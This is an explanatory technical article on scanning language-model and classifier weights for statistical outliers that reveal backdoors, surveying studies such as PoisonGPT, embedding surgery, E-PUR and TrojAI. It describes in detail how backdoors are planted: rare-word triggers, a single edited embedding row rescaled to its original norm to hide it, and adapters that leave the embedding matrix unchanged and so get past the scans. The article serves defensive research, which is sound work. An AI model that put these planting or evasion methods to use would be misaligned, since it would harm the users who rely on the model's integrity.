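# Scanning model weights and embedding norms for statistical outliers to detect tampering

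## What a weight scan measures

A weight scan is a statistical check for tampering in a neural network that does not require running the model. It examines the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The scan computes a simple statistic for each part of the network, such as the length of each row of a matrix, and flags values that are far from normal. It is mainly used on open-weight language models, which anyone can download, modify and republish.

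Many teams run models that someone outside the team has changed and could have tampered with. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, lists the usual ways teams get such models: they pay a contractor to fine-tune a model (train it further on extra data), download a fine-tuned model from a public hub, or receive regular updates from a supplier. Other users download a repackaged copy, which is the same model in another file format or at lower numerical precision.

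Huynh and Hardouin showed in *PoisonGPT* that a user might notice little sign of tampering. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The edited model and the original differed by 0.1% in accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark.

A tampered model is one whose weights someone has changed, by editing or training, to add behaviour its users did not ask for. Benign adaptation, meaning honest fine-tuning or editing, also changes weights, so a change alone does not prove tampering.

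### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small model SmolLM2-360M has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,144. The embedding matrix is a table with one row per token, and each row is a vector. The model reads a token by looking up its row.

That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The model multiplies the final vector by each row of the output projection, a second matrix with one row per token, to get a score for each token. It tends to write a token with a high score. Some models, including Gemma 3, use the same matrix for the embedding and the output projection, so editing a row changes both how the model reads that token and how likely it is to write it.

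Each layer in between has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another. Its query and key matrices set how much each position draws on earlier ones, and its value and output matrices set what information it takes from them. This output matrix is separate from the output projection at the end of the model. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, with matrices that read the running vector and one that writes back to it. Reading and writing matrices can hold different traces of the same tampering. Bulut searches the writing matrices, where the effect of a hidden behaviour should show. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches the reading matrices for the input that triggers the behaviour.

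A hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor if it appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. In a simple case built by Khilar, the model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a share of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the model learns to agree with whatever the user suggested. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor works. For a working backdoor in Khilar's experiments, this rate is close to 1.00, while accuracy on ordinary questions remains unchanged at about 0.88.

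Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a behaviour that only a specific phrase triggers. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases. The weights that produce the behaviour are in the file whether or not anyone types the phrase, which is the basic argument for scanning them. Bulut offers this argument as a reason to try scanning, but does not treat it as evidence that scanning works better than testing.

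### Norms, z-scores and singular values

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

The same sum taken over all entries of a matrix gives the Frobenius norm, a single number for the size of the whole matrix.

Often the interesting quantity is the size of a change. If the defender holds a reference checkpoint, a trusted copy of the model from which the suspect model was made, subtracting one from the other gives the weight difference:

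ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

A norm on its own says little, since 0.40 may be huge for one matrix and trivial for another. The z-score puts it on a common scale. It is the number of standard deviations by which a value lies above or below the mean of its baseline, the set of values that the scan treats as normal:

z = (value − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

Here is one case by hand, with rows of three entries where a real model has hundreds or thousands. In the reference checkpoint some token has the row (0.20, 0.50, −0.10). In the suspect model the row is (−0.20, 0.50, −0.10). The difference is (−0.40, 0, 0), and its norm is 0.40. Suppose that embedding rows normally shift by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then

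z = (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.01 = 35

A row that had shifted by 0.07 would have a z-score of 2, which is unremarkable. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) flags rows with a z-score above 3. That threshold is low for a large table, because even if the shifts were normally distributed, about 66 of 49,152 rows would exceed it by chance. A score of 35 is far more extreme, but it still measures only how unusual the row is. Tanveer warns against reading a z-score as a probability of malicious intent, and an honest fine-tune can also move a row a long way.

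The 0.05 and the 0.01 can come from the other rows of the same matrix or from the same token in several clean fine-tunes. Khilar uses the second baseline because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model turn out to affect much the same tokens. The two baselines can give different results for the same row. If every fine-tune moves a token a lot, its row is unusual compared with the other rows but normal compared with the same row in clean fine-tunes.

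Norms measure size and miss shape. For shape, scans use singular values. Any weight difference splits into a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece responds to one direction in the input (v), writes one direction in the output (u), and does so with a strength σ, its singular value. By convention σ₁ is the largest. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so two changes can have the same norm and quite different make-up. Take one change with singular values 7, 1 and 1, and another with 5, 5 and 1. Both have a norm of √51, about 7.1. In the first, the top singular value makes up 78% of the total (7 out of 9); in the second, 45% (5 out of 11).

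In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expect backdoors to produce concentrated weight changes, in which the top singular value makes up a large share of the total, because a backdoor is often one simple rule linking a trigger to a response. Rank-One Model Editing, the method behind PoisonGPT, is an extreme case. A rank-one edit has only one nonzero singular value, so that value makes up the entire total. Concentration doesn't prove bad intent, since plenty of honest fine-tuning is low-rank by design.

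The most common design of that sort is the LoRA adapter (for low-rank adaptation). Whoever trains one leaves the base model frozen and learns, for each chosen matrix, two thin matrices whose product is the change:

ΔW = BA

If B has r columns and A has r rows, their product has at most r nonzero singular values. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use r = 16, so for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix the two factors contain 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Adapters are usually distributed as small separate files that already contain the weight difference, so a scanner doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights. Once someone merges the adapter into the base model, the scanner has to subtract the original weights to get the difference.

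### Three kinds of scan

What a defender can compute depends on what else the defender holds.

With nothing but the suspect model, the only option is a single-model scan, which compares parts of the model with one another. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, did this for image classifiers. The last layer of such a network has one row per class, and a backdoor typically makes the network assign every triggered image to one target class. During training, the target's row therefore gets pushed up by features from images of every class, while each other row gets pushed up only by features from its own. Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and measure how far the highest average stands clear of the rest:

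Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose seven of eight classes have averages ranging from −0.01 to 0.03, and the eighth has an average of 0.09. Then Q is 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.6. This exceeds 0.468, the threshold that standard tables give for eight values at 90% confidence, so the scan flags the model and identifies the class. The scan requires no data or other models. But the test is meant for a single outlier in a small sample, so it can't be applied directly to an output projection with tens of thousands of rows.

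A reference scan measures the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of the model it came from, so the defender needs to know which model that was and have a trustworthy copy of it. The scan can detect changes that don't show up when the suspect model is examined alone. In the worked example, the edited row's norm is √0.30, about 0.55, both before and after the edit. A single-model scan of row norms would find nothing unusual, but the reference scan gives the row a z-score of 35. Tanveer distinguishes strictly between the two kinds of scan, because nobody can compute these row scores without the reference checkpoint, and a statistic taken within the suspect model would be "a different algorithm" that needs its own validation. An error rate measured for one kind of scan is not evidence of the other's error rate.

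A population scan compares the suspect model with a set of other models. Usually the set is labelled, with some models known to be clean and others known to contain backdoors, and a classifier learns to separate the two. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, describes how researchers reduce each model to a list of numbers (means, standard deviations, norms, singular values and so on) and train a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on the lists. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. The five are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (low when a few dominate), and the kurtosis of the entries (high when a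 few are extreme).

Calibrating a scan requires a set of models already labelled clean or poisoned. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated separately for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters each time. Small sets give worse results. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a competition round in which 210 training models were split among nine combinations of task and architecture. That left about 23 models per classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After the researchers added more training models, the average score rose to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

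A less demanding version uses a population of only clean models. Khilar's method needs the base checkpoint and about five clean fine-tunes of it. In Bulut's method, the defender makes up to 30 clean fine-tunes by training the trusted base model on their own data. Both methods combine a reference scan with a population scan, because they compute a model's weight difference from the base and compare it with the differences that honest training produces. This is probably the most realistic arrangement for a team that knows its base model and has the compute for some training runs. Someone who has downloaded a merged model of unclear origin can only use a single-model scan, or a classifier that someone else trained on models that may not resemble it.

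### What a hash or signature can settle

Software distributors have an older defence against altered files, which is to publish signed hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and in practice changing even one byte gives a different fingerprint. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to an identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes this process for models, which usually come as several large files. The publisher computes a hash for each file and signs a list of the hashes. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk, and accepts the model only if all of them match. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has turned this into a standard format.

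The hash has to come from a trustworthy source. Tanveer points out that a hash from the same untrusted page as the model shows only that the download matches what the page offered. A properly authenticated hash shows that the file is the one its publisher issued, which is much stronger evidence than any statistic. Google (2023) argues that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, since the altered model would either fail verification or be traceable to whoever signed it. This is correct, but the user still has to notice that the valid signature belongs to "EleuterAI" rather than EleutherAI.

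The check cannot show that the publisher's model is harmless. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes that hashes and signatures verify integrity only against the source and do not cover changes made before publication. Bulut's attacker acts before publication, either as the supplier or by slipping poisoned examples into the supplier's training data. In the second case, the supplier signs a backdoored model in good faith and every hash matches. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

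Comparing the hashes of a fine-tuned model and its base cannot reveal tampering, because fine-tuning changes the weights, so the hashes differ even when the fine-tune is honest. A weight scan measures where the weights have changed, by how much and in what pattern.

A weight scan misses tampering in other parts of a model file. In November 2026, Düzgün reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a search of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. All five were in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. The attackers had tampered with the chat template, a small program in the file that assembles the text the model reads. In the largest campaign, they had also added a Windows trojan after the last block of weights, in a part of the file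 that the loading software doesn't read. A weight scan reads neither the template nor the added bytes, but the attackers rewrote the templates days after the first upload, so anyone who had kept the original hash could have detected that the file had changed.

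## The case for scanning embedding rows

The embedding matrix is a sensible place to start a scan because each row belongs to one token. If a row is an outlier, the defender can type its token into the model and see what happens, whereas an outlier in a feed-forward matrix gives them only a location and a number. Checking the embedding matrix also takes little compute. In Phi-2, a 2.78-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, it has 51,200 rows of 2,560 entries, a little under 5% of the weights.

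### Why a rare trigger stands out

Fine-tuning changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as that weight changes. An embedding row enters the calculation only where its token occurs in the text, so its gradient is a sum over those positions:

gradient of row i = Σ gradient of the input vector at position t, over all t where the token is i

If a token never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its embedding row gets no gradient and changes only through weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. A trigger occurs in every poisoned example, and each time the gradient pushes its row towards the same target behaviour.

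Attackers have reasons to choose rare words as triggers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) point out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a common word such as "the" would activate the backdoor on unrelated text, where someone would probably notice, and that the user's own fine-tuning would tend to overwrite the backdoor. The most practical triggers are therefore the tokens whose embedding rows otherwise change least, which is the strongest argument for scanning the embedding matrix first. If training updates the matrix at all, an attacker who avoids creating an outlier there may have to accept a more conspicuous or less durable trigger.

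The argument is clearest for classifiers built on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that researchers fine-tune to sort text into classes. These classifiers use the embedding matrix only to look up input tokens. In a model that shares the matrix with its output projection, each training step also adjusts the rows of tokens absent from the text, because the model learns to score them lower. These adjustments are small but not zero for rare tokens, which already have very low probabilities. Most of the published evidence on trigger rows comes from BERT.

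### Early attacks on trigger rows

Kurita and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes poisoned BERT weights for other people to fine-tune. The backdoor has to survive fine-tuning that the attacker doesn't control. Their triggers were the rare strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". In a step they called embedding surgery, they replaced each trigger's embedding row with the average of the rows for ten words associated with the target class. For positive film reviews, those would be words like "great" and "amazing". They then trained the whole model on poisoned data, with a penalty that discouraged changes the user's fine-tuning would undo.

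They tested the result on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. After fine-tuning, the triggers made the model label 100% of negative reviews as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. The method also worked with the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers.

In one follow-up test, the user's fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and smaller batches. The full attack then succeeded on 63.1% of negative reviews, compared with 38.6% for surgery alone and 50.5% for the poisoned training without surgery. So the replaced rows carried some of the backdoor, but much of it was in the rest of the network.

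Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, put a backdoor in one embedding row. They froze everything else in a fine-tuned BERT classifier and learned a new vector for the trigger, which changed 768 numbers. On SST-2 the attack success rate was 100%, and accuracy stayed at 92.55% because no ordinary test sentence contained the trigger, so none used the altered row. Training the attack on sentences from WikiText-103, a general text corpus, instead of film reviews gave the same two figures. When Yang and colleagues used that corpus to poison the whole model in the conventional way, accuracy fell to 62.39%.

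They also scaled the new row back to its original norm, to make it less conspicuous. As in the earlier worked example, this hides the edit from a single-model scan of row norms but not from a reference scan. If a row of norm r keeps its length and turns through an angle θ, it shifts by

‖δ‖ = 2r sin(θ/2)

A turn of 60 degrees, for example, shifts the row by its full length, while every other row has a shift of zero.

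Kurita and colleagues suggested inserting every word of the vocabulary into sample sentences, recording how often each one flips the prediction, and plotting this rate against the word's frequency. Their triggers stood out clearly in the sentiment and toxicity tasks, but less clearly in spam detection, where the attack itself was weaker. Yang and colleagues recommended a similar test with rare words. Both tests require running the model on every candidate, which is feasible for single words but not for long phrases. Neither team proposed measuring embedding shifts.

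### Dividing out word frequency

*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses the shift of each embedding row to compute a score. Its method, Embedding Purification (E-PUR), is a reference scan that requires the suspect classifier, the original BERT from an official source, and a table of word frequencies from a large body of ordinary text.

The first step is to subtract the original row from the suspect row and take the norm of the difference, ‖δᵢ‖. Ranking words by this number alone would be misleading, because common words occur often in any fine-tuning data and their rows move a lot for innocent reasons. The second step therefore divides by the logarithm of the word's frequency fᵢ:

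score of word i = ‖δᵢ‖ / log max(fᵢ, 20)

Suppose two rows have both shifted by 0.69, one for a word that occurs a million times in the frequency table and the other for a word that occurs 20 times. With natural logarithms, the first scores 0.69 / 13.8 = 0.05 and the second scores 0.69 / 3.0 = 0.23, because the same shift is much more surprising in the rarer word. The formula needs the floor of 20 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Without a floor, the formula would divide by zero for a word that occurs once and give inflated scores to words that occur two or three times.

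The logarithm comes from Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), who modelled training as a random walk in which the distance from the starting weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues treat each occurrence of a word in the fine-tuning data as one step for its row, and assume that ordinary words occur in that data roughly in proportion to their general frequency. Under those assumptions, ‖δᵢ‖ grows like log fᵢ, and the score is about the same for all ordinary words. A trigger breaks this pattern because it occurs far more often in the poisoned data than in normal text. If the attacker also edited the row directly, the edit adds to the displacement from training.

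In a backdoored SST-2 classifier, the trigger scored 0.4353 and all other words scored below 0.1, a wide gap but from only one model. The proportionality assumption is the weak point, because when a hospital fine-tunes BERT on clinical notes, many words that are rare in general text will appear thousands of times, and the formula would give them high scores too.

The third step resets the 200 highest-scoring rows, 0.7% of BERT's 30,522, to their values in the original BERT. Resetting 100 gave similar results, and resetting more than 1,000 slightly reduced accuracy. The trigger only has to rank in the top 200, which is much easier than ranking first. But E-PUR resets 200 rows in every model, clean or not, so it is a repair method. The experiments don't establish how often a clean model would have a row that looks like a trigger.

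### How much the reset achieves

Zhang and colleagues combined E-PUR with Fine-mixing, which repairs the rest of the network. The defender keeps a random share of the suspect model's weights, resets the others to their original BERT values, and then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean set, which had 64 examples in most experiments. The defender keeps the smallest share that reaches a chosen accuracy, which was 89% for SST-2.

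They tested the combination on seven SST-2 backdoors, each with a 100% attack success rate. Some attacks started from a clean classifier and others from the original BERT.

| Attack | After Fine-mixing alone | After Fine-mixing and E-PUR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, trigger word | 17.12% | 14.19% |
| The same, starting from the original BERT | 33.33% | 22.75% |
| One edited row | 44.63% | 14.25% |
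| Embedding surgery and poisoned data | 11.71% | 14.64% |
| The same, starting from the original BERT | 10.36% | 13.06% |
| Poisoned data, trigger sentence | 37.61% | 17.78% |
| The same, starting from the original BERT | 20.50% | 17.79% |

With both repairs, the reported average attack success rate is 16.64%, and average accuracy fell from 91.70% to 89.53%. A success rate of zero isn't realistic, because a clean classifier also makes mistakes. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a clean SST-2 model assigned the target class to 8.96% of the triggered inputs. Fine-mixing without E-PUR left an average of about 25%, so most of the drop from 100% came from mixing and retraining, and the embedding scan contributed about eight percentage points. The scan helped most against the single edited row and didn't help against embedding surgery.

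A second comparison isolates the effect of E-PUR better. Fine-pruning, an older repair, sets some of the suspect model's weights to zero and then retrains it on clean data. Alone, it left all seven backdoors at 100%. Adding E-PUR lowered the average to 62.03%. The four attacks that relied only on poisoned data stayed at 100%, so the three with edited rows fell to about 11% on average. Resetting rows removed backdoors that the attacker had put in the rows but had no visible effect on those that training had spread through the network. The scan may still have ranked the trigger highly in those four models, which would have made it useful for finding the trigger even though the repair failed.

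The 17% on SST-2 is close to the best case, and results were worse on harder tasks. QQP and QNLI are datasets in which the model judges a pair of sentences. With 64 clean examples, one trigger-sentence backdoor still worked on 88.71% of QQP inputs and 86.02% of QNLI inputs after both repairs. With 512 examples, the rates fell to 37.75% and 21.85%. A follow-up paper, *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reports that Fine-mixing left BERT backdoors working on 39.75% of inputs with a trigger word and 52.07% with a trigger sentence, averaged over four datasets.

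### Retraining only the embedding matrix

In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) consider a different user, who wants to train a clean model on a dataset that may contain poisoned examples. They deliberately produce shifts in the embeddings, rather than measuring them in a finished model, by training only the embedding matrix on the suspect data and freezing all other weights. Everything the model learns from the data, including the backdoor, then has to be stored in that matrix. In their example with a rare-word trigger, the gap between trigger rows and ordinary rows was nearly ten times as large as when they trained all the weights.

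That comparison is also relevant to scans of finished models. When an attacker trains the whole network, changes to the other layers produce much of the backdoor's effect, so the trigger's row moves far less than it could and a scan has a smaller change to detect.

The method has three detection rounds, and each flags a small fixed share of the tokens whose rows moved furthest:

1. Train the embedding matrix inside the full model, with the other layers frozen.
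2. Remove the layers between the embedding matrix and the final classifier, and train the embedding matrix again. With so little network left, the link between a trigger word and its class has to show up in the rows.
3. Delete the tokens flagged in the second round from the data and repeat that round, so that weaker triggers can come to the surface.

The defender pools the flagged tokens. In each flagged row, they replace only the entries that changed a lot with the corresponding entries of the padding token, a filler that carries no meaning. They then briefly fine-tune the model on clean data.

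Jiang and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on three datasets. For rare words and fixed phrases, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 6% on all three, and accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. For writing style, the attack success rate fell to between 5% and 11%. Sentence structure was the hardest trigger to counter, with attack success rates of 24.36% on SST-2, 12.77% on the toxicity dataset OLID and 37.39% on AG News, a set of headlines. The method can work on sentence-structure triggers because they bring in particular words, such as "when" and "if". On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, the attack success rate fell to 5.17% for a phrase and 22.09% for sentence structure.

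They also tested whether a trigger's row moves only because the trigger occurs often. They inserted a trigger into 10% of the examples, leaving the labels alone in one run and switching them to the target class in another. The row moved much further with switched labels, although the trigger was equally frequent in both runs. This suggests that the frequency argument behind E-PUR is only part of the explanation. Ordinary words occur in many contexts, so their gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, while a trigger's gradients point in similar directions and add up. This helps row scans, because the row of a common word in a clean dataset should move less than that of an equally frequent trigger.

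Jiang and colleagues also tested E-PUR's repair step, which resets flagged rows to their pretrained values. A phrase trigger still worked 99.88% of the time after this reset, compared with about 5% when they replaced the rows with the padding token's values instead. The phrase was made of ordinary words ("I watched a 3D movie"), and the rest of the network had probably learned to react to those words with roughly their normal vectors, so restoring the vectors changed little. Resetting a suspicious row to its pretrained values therefore does not guarantee that the model is safe.

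Someone who has only a downloaded model can't use this method, because every round trains on the suspect data, which publishers of fine-tuned models often don't release. Jiang and colleagues also leave open whether the method works on more advanced language models.

### A small edit to Phi-2

Tanveer provides more recent measurements on generative models, made without any retraining by the defender. The main example is a Phi-2 model edited to write a short marker when it reads the trigger. The edit took 300 optimisation steps, which ran in five and a half minutes. It changed 6,092 of the model's 2,779,683,840 stored numbers, about 0.0002%, all in the embedding matrix and the output projection.

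On eight ordinary prompts, the edited Phi-2 was almost indistinguishable from the original, and both models ranked the same next token first at every position Tanveer checked. The average KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, was 0.000015. Two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned with identical settings but different random seeds differed by 0.0566, nearly 4,000 times as much. Eight prompts are a small sample, but a defender who tested the edited model without knowing the trigger would have had little reason to suspect it.

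The reference scan, by contrast, used the other rows of each changed matrix as the baseline. Three rows exceeded the threshold of 3, and the largest z-score was 226.27.

That number looks like a measure of how violent the edit was, but it isn't one. Suppose a single row out of N shifts by d and the others don't move. The mean shift is d/N and the standard deviation is d√(N − 1)/N, so

z = (d − d/N) / (d√(N − 1)/N) = √(N − 1)

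The size of the edit cancels out of the score, which is high because almost nothing else in the matrix moved. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27, exactly the reported score. A shift a thousand times smaller would have scored the same. If the attacker had shifted 20 rows equally, each would have scored only about 51, even though more of the model had changed.

Tanveer made the same measurement on six other edited models, using the matrices each edit had changed, so these scores don't all come from embedding rows.

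| Model | Backdoor worked when checked | Rows flagged | Largest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Yes | 3 | 226.27 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 3 | 137.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | Not reported | 104.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 55 | 95.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | Not reported | 91.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 23 | 41.84 |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 20 | 27.92 |

The other models' scores range from 27.92 to 137.86, all far above the threshold. The number of edited rows probably explains much of the spread. Three of the seven edits didn't produce the target output when Tanveer checked them, yet they scored higher than two that did, so the score doesn't show whether a backdoor works.

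These results strongly support scanning in one situation, when someone has edited a few rows of a published model and is passing it off as the original or as a lightly changed copy. Even then, the z-score adds little to plain subtraction, which would show that three rows differ and the rest are identical. The z-score is more useful when the suspect model is a real fine-tune and thousands of rows have changed. However, the trigger's row then has to stand out from real variation, which lowers the scores, and Tanveer's rule also flagged a fine-tune that had not been tampered with. An attacker may also try to keep the scores low, although none of the nine constrained attempts that Tanveer completed produced the target output.

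### When the embedding matrix does not change

The main objection to these scans is that many fine-tunes leave the embedding matrix unchanged. LoRA adapters usually change only attention and feed-forward matrices. If the embedding matrix was frozen, then δᵢ = 0 for every token, including the trigger. Every E-PUR score is then zero, so the "top 200" is an arbitrary list, and the z-score is zero divided by zero. Better thresholds or a larger baseline can't help, because the matrix contains no information about the fine-tune.

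Full fine-tuning was normal for BERT in 2020, when Kurita and colleagues published their attack, but it takes a lot of computing resources for a model with billions of parameters, and developers routinely freeze the embedding matrix to save memory. An attacker who poisons a dataset and trains an ordinary adapter on it avoids the embedding scan without trying to.

A backdoor can leave the embedding matrix unchanged, as it did in two of Tanveer's test models, both made from Llama-3.2-3B. In one, the attacker edited three feed-forward matrices so that the model would write a tool request when the trigger appeared in its input. The largest row z-score in those matrices was 20.43. The other model got its backdoor from a LoRA adapter trained on poisoned data. Tanveer merged the adapter into the model, and the merge changed 196 matrices, seven in each of the model's 28 layers.

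Newer tests of the simplest row scan are also discouraging. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a November 2026 paper, includes a method that ranks tokens by how far fine-tuning moved their input embeddings. The winners of a trojan-detection competition had used this method.

That ranking failed to find the trigger among 72,558 candidate tokens in any of the backdoored models that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tested.

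If every row has a shift of exactly zero, the defender should therefore record the embedding check as not applicable rather than passed. Any trace of the trigger must then be in the later matrices that take the token's vector as input, which are the ones Khilar searches.

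## The case for scanning the rest of the network

After a backdoored model recognises its trigger, it must carry that information to the point where it generates its answer, and then produce a different answer. The attention, feed-forward and output matrices perform these steps, so scanning them may reveal tampering that leaves no trace in the embedding matrix.

Scanning more of the network creates many more places for a harmless outlier to appear. If each of the 196 matrices that Tanveer's merged adapter changed had a 1% chance of looking abnormal in a clean model, about two would. An outlier is also harder to interpret when it doesn't point to a token. Researchers have responded either by learning from labelled models what a backdoor looks like or by translating the weight change back into tokens.

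### The last layer of an image classifier

Some of the earliest evidence comes from the Q-test that Fields and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2021, where each row of the last layer belongs to one class. The training rule explains why a backdoor's target class should stand out. For one training image, the row of class i changes by

change in row i = η(yᵢ − pᵢ)z

where η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the probability the model currently gives to class i, and z is the vector of features that reaches the last layer. Most image classifiers replace negative features with zero, so no entry of z is below zero. The average of a row therefore rises when the image has that row's label and falls when it doesn't.

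Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a stop sign and labels it "speed limit". The model gives "stop" a probability of 0.85 and "speed limit" 0.10. The speed-limit row changes by +0.90ηz and the stop row by −0.85ηz. Poisoned images from other classes also add to the speed-limit row and subtract from the rows of their original classes, so the additions collect in one row while the subtractions are spread over all the others.

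This argument holds only if the trigger works on images of every class and the features are never negative. It does not transfer directly to language models, because the vector that reaches their output projection has entries of both signs. A high average weight therefore has no special meaning in those models.

The main test used 174 backdoored and 502 clean classifiers from seven architecture families. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Instagram filters, which alter the whole image, were harder to detect. The paper's text gives 2% missed and 9% false alarms for them, but its results table lists 16.3% missed at that false alarm rate. According to the table, missing fewer than 5% would mean flagging 44.6% of clean models. The table fits better with the paper's remark that more of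 the filter models had low scores.

Smaller experiments brought the total to more than 700 models, and Fields and colleagues report 100% detection on the datasets most common in backdoor research. One of these experiments, on German traffic signs, tested whether class size alone could explain why the target's row stands out. Poisoning often adds images to the target class, and a bigger class might have a bigger row. But the target's row stood out both for a class with 210 original training images and for one with 2,250.

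The scan needs only one model, but the 0.38 threshold came from looking at the labelled models in the test. Someone with a single classifier would have to use the standard tables, which give 0.468 for eight classes, and would miss more backdoors.

### Features from every layer

In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme, which tested the use of labelled models across many kinds of network. Research teams built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the features that the teams computed for each block of weights. Besides simple statistics and norms, they used histograms, which count how many weights fall into each of, for example, 100 ranges. Some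 histograms ignore the sign of the weight. The teams also used singular values, either directly or in combinations such as the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by σ₁².

The stable rank is roughly the number of directions that matter. Of the two changes compared earlier, the one with singular values 7, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 51/49, or 1.04, and the one with 5, 5 and 1 has 51/25, or 2.04.

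These features also avoid a problem with comparing models weight by weight. The neurons in a hidden layer can be in any order without affecting what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them, so a weight in row 10 of one model may correspond to a weight in row 400 of another. Reordering the rows and columns of a matrix changes neither its histogram nor its singular values.

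The linear classifier from *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions* works on individual weights instead. It subtracts a reference model, rescales each block of weights, and selects the 25 blocks and then the 1,000 weights that best separate the labelled models. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of those weights into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

The results below are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

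| Round | Statistics and singular values | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | Not reported |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | Not reported |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | Not reported |

Most of these scores are high, and some of the scans were quick. The statistics-based detector evaluated all the models in the first malware round in about ten minutes. The object detection round took 34 hours, and the results were poor. Another entry reached 0.93 in that round, so it was possible to tell the models apart, but these features didn't separate them.

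AUC also doesn't measure whether a detector's probabilities are reliable. The programme measured this with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises a detector for being confident and wrong. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. In the third malware round, the statistics-based detector ranked the models better than chance but scored 0.97, so its probabilities were more misleading than a constant 50%.

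Subtracting a reference model helped in several rounds. It raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 in question answering and from 0.90 to 0.96 in an earlier object-detection round, but made no difference in the two reinforcement-learning rounds. A shared starting point also matters. For image classifiers trained from random weights, sorting the weights of each block by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. For classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, sorting lowered the AUC, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because their neurons were still in the same order and sorting discarded useful information. Fine-tunes of an open-weight language model also share a starting point, which is encouraging for scans that compare their weights position by position.

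Detection got worse as models got larger, even with the same dataset and trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can be spread across many small changes in a large network but requires a few big changes in a small one. A network with more capacity than its task needs can also absorb a backdoor with little visible disturbance. They recommend caution about the trend because larger models also produce more features, and a classifier with more features needs more labelled models to learn from.

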